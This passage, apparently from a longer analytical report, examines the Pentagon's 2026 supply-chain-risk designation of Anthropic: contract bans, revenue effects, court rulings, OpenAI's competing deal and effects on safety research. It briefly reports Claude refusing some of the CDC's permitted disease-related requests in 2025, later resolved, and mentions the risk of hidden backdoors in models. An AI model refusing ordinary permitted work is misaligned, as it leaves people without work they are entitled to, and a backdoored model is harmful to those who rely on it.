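The surviving designation bars contractors from supplying or using Claude "as part of the performance of the contract". The Pentagon enforces this through a standard contract clause, and contractors have also been asked to certify that they do not use Anthropic's products. The National Law Review notes that it is unclear whether the ban covers, for example, an accounting system that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports military work. Some contractors may therefore drop Claude altogether.

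Suppose an aircraft maker spends $10 million a year on Claude, including $1 million on work for the Pentagon. Keeping the two kinds of work separate would cost it $2 million a year, and a rival model is almost as good. The aircraft maker would probably switch to the rival for all its work, so Anthropic would lose the full $10 million even though the rule applies only to the Pentagon work.

Hegseth's original announcement went further and would have barred the aircraft maker from using Claude even for airliners. Lin blocked that ban on 26 March, four weeks after the announcement, and later ruled that the law Hegseth relied on did not authorise it.

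Some customers hesitated for other reasons. Anthropic told the court, according to The Standard, that one financial technology company had cut a $10 million contract to $5 million because of the "situation" with the Pentagon. Another customer paused a $15 million contract, and talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million ran into trouble. A partner using Claude for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a rival, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected future sales.

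### The forecast of billions in losses

Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, forecast in a sworn statement that the government's actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average, so a loss of $2 billion would be at least 20 times that. Rao estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue were at risk from Pentagon work alone, so most of the forecast loss would have come from other customers.

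If Rao was right, Anthropic probably stood to lose much more profit elsewhere from exclusion (L in the earlier model) than it made on government sales (G), which contradicts the spending-limit argument.

However, Anthropic made this forecast as a litigant seeking an urgent halt to the ban. Rao had allowed for some customers reading the ban in the broadest way, and Lin blocked the broadest version within weeks. The four examples above total about $300 million, but about $280 million of that was business Anthropic hoped to win. Axios reported that Anthropic's lawyer told a hearing that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts. The company's written evidence describes more than 100 worried inquiries, which is a weaker claim.

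Anthropic's annualised revenue then rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Particle News. Its quarterly revenue increased by about $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, more than twice a $2 billion loss. The appeals court's majority doubted that the designation had badly damaged Anthropic's reputation, and noted that the company's reported value had since passed $900 billion.

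The ban may still have hurt Anthropic despite this growth. But Anthropic was short of computing power, so it could probably use the capacity freed by a departing customer to serve another. Exclusion is a weaker threat to a company that already has more demand than it can meet.

The government has quicker ways to stop a company's sales. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of Anthropic's newest models, and the company disabled both models for all customers until the department lifted the restrictions, according to Mint. The Pentagon's ban hurt Anthropic mostly through customers' reactions, which the Pentagon could not fully control.

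### Why the threat did not work

The Pentagon also needed Claude, which weakened its threat to stop buying from Anthropic. *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. Fortune (2026) reports that by mid-June, more than three months after the ban, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other suppliers, so up to a third still ran on Claude. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to deploy Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

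Accepting the Pentagon's terms would have taken almost no engineering, because Anthropic only had to delete its limits from a contract. But Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", and it might also have lost staff and customers who agreed with them. Refusing brought in some new users. After OpenAI signed its own deal, a consumer boycott helped make Claude the most popular app in the App Store. The effect of compliance on other sales (E in the model) may therefore have been negative. The model does not cover companies that would refuse even at a loss.

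A company with less money or weaker convictions might have given in, so one refusal by a fast-growing company is weak evidence about how often such threats would work.

### OpenAI's agreement and the other suppliers

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement hours after Hegseth's announcement about Anthropic. OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" and described the limits on surveillance and weapons by citing existing laws and Pentagon policies. Tillipman points out that this leaves the government to decide what the limits mean. Anthropic had wanted explicit bans that it could enforce itself.

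Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Within three days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an amendment that bars the military from intentionally using the system to spy on Americans in the United States. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use its services. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could still allow the military to collect information about Americans as a by-product of another task.

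OpenAI relies on technology as well as contract terms. It says it runs the models only in the cloud, controls the filters that check how people use them, and keeps staff with security clearances involved. In *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?*, Tillipman suggests that these controls could restrict the military more in practice than the terms Anthropic wanted. But OpenAI has not published the full agreement, and the terms it has disclosed do not settle what happens if a filter blocks a lawful request.

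The Pentagon therefore got the wording it wanted from a competitor, though perhaps not a model without restrictions. It is hard to say how much the punishment of Anthropic influenced OpenAI, which also stood to gain the business Anthropic was losing. There is better evidence that employees and users influenced OpenAI, which amended its terms within days of their criticism.

Much less is known about what other suppliers accepted. Hegseth told Anthropic that other companies had never raised its concerns, and Altman told his staff he assumed xAI would do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Hegseth was trying to win a negotiation and Altman was defending an unpopular deal, so neither remark is good evidence of what xAI or Google agreed to. Microsoft asked the court to suspend the ban temporarily, arguing that technology companies would otherwise have to change their products and contracts immediately.

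### Whether any safety research changed

There is no public sign that the dispute led Anthropic, OpenAI or the Pentagon to start or stop any safety research. The argument was about which uses a contract should allow. Anthropic cited its tests of Claude to explain why it opposed autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon did not make further testing a condition of the deal.

The court record includes one case in which Anthropic responded to a problem with refusals, but it came before the dispute and involved no threat. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests. The agency needed a tool that would discuss diseases, and Anthropic fixed the problem through ordinary customer support, working with the government and its partners.

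The Pentagon's stated fear could have been a reason to fund research. Michael warned that a model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, which is close to the problem IARPA's TrojAI programme had studied. Replacing Claude with other black-box models does little to reduce this risk. The Pentagon and cloud companies already test each new Claude model before the military uses it, and the Pentagon could have required tougher tests from every supplier or paid researchers to develop better ones.

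The appeals court's ruling may even discourage some safety work. The majority treated restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude as manipulation. It also cited Claude's past refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A company that wants Pentagon contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models. If a developer builds a separate military version of its model, as Anthropic did, its other customers may notice no difference.

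A government that cared more about safety could try to use the same power to promote it, for example by excluding any developer that refuses outside testing. Most of the large American developers already let the government test their models, so they might accept such a demand more readily than Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's. But the two laws in this dispute may not allow such an exclusion, because both concern what somebody might do to a product the government uses, not whether its developer does too little safety research. An agency would have a stronger legal basis for making testing a condition of its contracts, but a developer that refused would then lose only the government's own business.
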